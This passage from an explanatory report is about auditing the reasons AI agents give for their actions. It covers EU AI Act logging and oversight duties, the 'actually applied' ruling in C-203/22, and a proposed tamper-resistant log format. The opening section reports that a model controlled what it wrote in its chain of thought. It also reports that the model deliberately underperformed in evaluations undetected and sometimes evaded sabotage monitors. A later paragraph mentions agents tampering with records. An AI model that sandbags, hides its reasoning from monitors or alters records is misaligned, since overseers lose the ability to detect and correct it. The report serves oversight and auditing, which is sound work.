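Eight days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer reading its reasoning is less able to detect what it is doing. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

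Astra's system card reports a "substantial" decrease in monitorability across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a trade publication, puts control over the chain of thought at 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. It also reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which leaves less legible traces. If so, more of the computation behind an action may never appear as text.

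OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That comparison would be less reassuring if the flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, because a model that wrote less incriminating text would get fewer flags for the same conduct.

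Laboratory tests had already given reasons not to treat written reasoning as a full account of a decision. Astra adds a more specific problem for investigators, because if a model can control what it writes, the absence of a stated motive is weaker evidence that the motive was absent. METR's finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people would carry less weight if the agents had been instances of Astra. OpenAI itself concludes that the results reinforce the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

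### Networks, grids and vehicles

No operator of a live mobile network, power grid or vehicle fleet appears to have published an audit of the reasons its agent gave for individual decisions. The evidence on such agents comes mainly from simulators and recorded data. Terra and colleagues ran their rules in a simulated antenna network, CEMA and AXIS explained simulated traffic, and the labels for *Alpamayo-R1* came from recorded driving.

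A simulator can miss the faults that an audit in the field would look for, such as a stuck sensor, a drifting clock, or an update that changes the policy but not the program that explains it. Operators may have checked for such faults privately, but outsiders cannot use those checks.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies its logging and oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including credit scoring, recruitment, and safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that only allocates radio capacity may not qualify, because recital 55 describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Under Article 2, the duties below don't apply to cars,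 which have their own approval rules, but lawmakers must take the Act's technical requirements into account when they update those rules.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the record must include at least the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. None of these fields is a reason for the system's output, and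 the article doesn't require enough detail for a replay.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers (the organizations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply complete, correct and clear instructions. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and how to collect and interpret the logs. The requirement to be correct applies to the instructions, not to each reason the system later gives.

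Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. If an agent gave false reasons for its actions, that would hinder all of this, but the article sets no test for detecting them.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The articles don't mention keeping the version of the agent's policy that produced the logs. An operator could therefore keep every log entry but retrain the agent monthly and delete the old versions, and an auditor then couldn't rerun the logged decisions.

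Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover the critical infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, including the grid and traffic controllers for which triggered-action statements seem best suited. Article 86 may formally apply already because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on a classification in the postponed part.

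### "Actually applied"

The clearest legal requirement to give a true reason comes from data protection law, which is already in force. Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result.

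An explanation that describes some other procedure would fail this standard, however sensible it sounded. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court said that giving the person a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be enough.

In the terms used here, that is a reason in the behaviour, and an auditor with access to the scoring system could test it by changing the same data and running the system again. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. At least one outsider can therefore examine what the explanation is based on.

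The ruling covers automated decisions about people, so nobody could use it to request an explanation of why a fan came on. The table gives one reading of what each provision requires.

| Provision | Record | Intelligible reason | True reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Yes | No | No |
| Article 13 | No | Output that deployers can interpret | Only the instructions must be correct |
| Article 14 | No | Output that overseers can interpret | Implied, with no test |
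| Articles 19 and 26 (retention) | Yes, for at least six months | No | No |
| Article 86 | No | Yes, for people adversely affected | Implied, with no test |
| C-203/22 | No | Yes | Yes |

### A log entry that somebody could check

An operator who wanted its agent's reasons to be testable would have to record more than the AI Act specifies. The entry below is an invented example for the statement "raised the allocation, triggered by a very low data rate, influence 0.8". Influence is defined as in the earlier replay audit.

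| Field | Example | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and step number | 14:03:07.200 UTC, step 88,412 | Did the trigger come before the action? |
| Policy version | Digest of the weights, and where the operator stores them | Which agent should an auditor rerun? |
| Full observation | Data rate 1.4 Mb/s, plus every other input in its raw form | What did the agent receive? |
| Sensor status | Last reading 40 ms old, no fault | Was the reading a fair picture of the network? |
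| Memory | State carried over from step 88,411 | Did earlier steps affect this one? |
| Seed and sampling method | Seed 5519, and the version of the code that picks the action | Does a rerun reproduce the same action? |
| Action chosen | Raise from 20 to 25 units of capacity | What did the policy decide? |
| Action carried out | Same, no override | Did another program or a person step in? |
| Boundary for "very low" | Below 2.0 Mb/s, the lowest fifth of readings at this step | Was the description of the trigger accurate? |
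| Statement as issued | The sentence above, word for word | What exactly did the operator claim? |
| Kind of reason | In the behaviour, for this step only | Which test could prove it wrong? |
| Definition of influence | Fall in the probability of a raise when only the data-rate reading changes, to its median of 6.5 Mb/s | What does the 0.8 measure? |
| Result of the change | Probability falls from 0.93 to 0.14 | Does the auditor's rerun give the same numbers? |
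| Author of the sentence | Template version 3 (for a language model, its version and full prompt) | Could any words have come from somewhere other than the data? |
| Recorder | A separate service that the agent can't write to | Could the agent have altered the entry? |
| Digest of the previous entry | A short code | Has anyone changed or removed an earlier entry? |

The sentence rounds the difference between the two probabilities to 0.8. An operator that used SIA's score instead would have to log the counts and settings used to calculate it.

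Several fields address problems that METR ran into. With exact times, METR would not have had to estimate them, and with a stored, runnable copy of the policy, it could have tested motives as well as read about them. A separate recorder would have made the tampering harder, but agents that can break into other systems may reach the recorder too, so it would help to send the digests regularly to someone outside the organization.

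Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle for a small controller. If each entry takes two kilobytes, an agent that acts ten times a second produces about 1.7 gigabytes a day, or roughly 316 gigabytes in six months. The operator also needs to store the policy versions, but only one copy of each.
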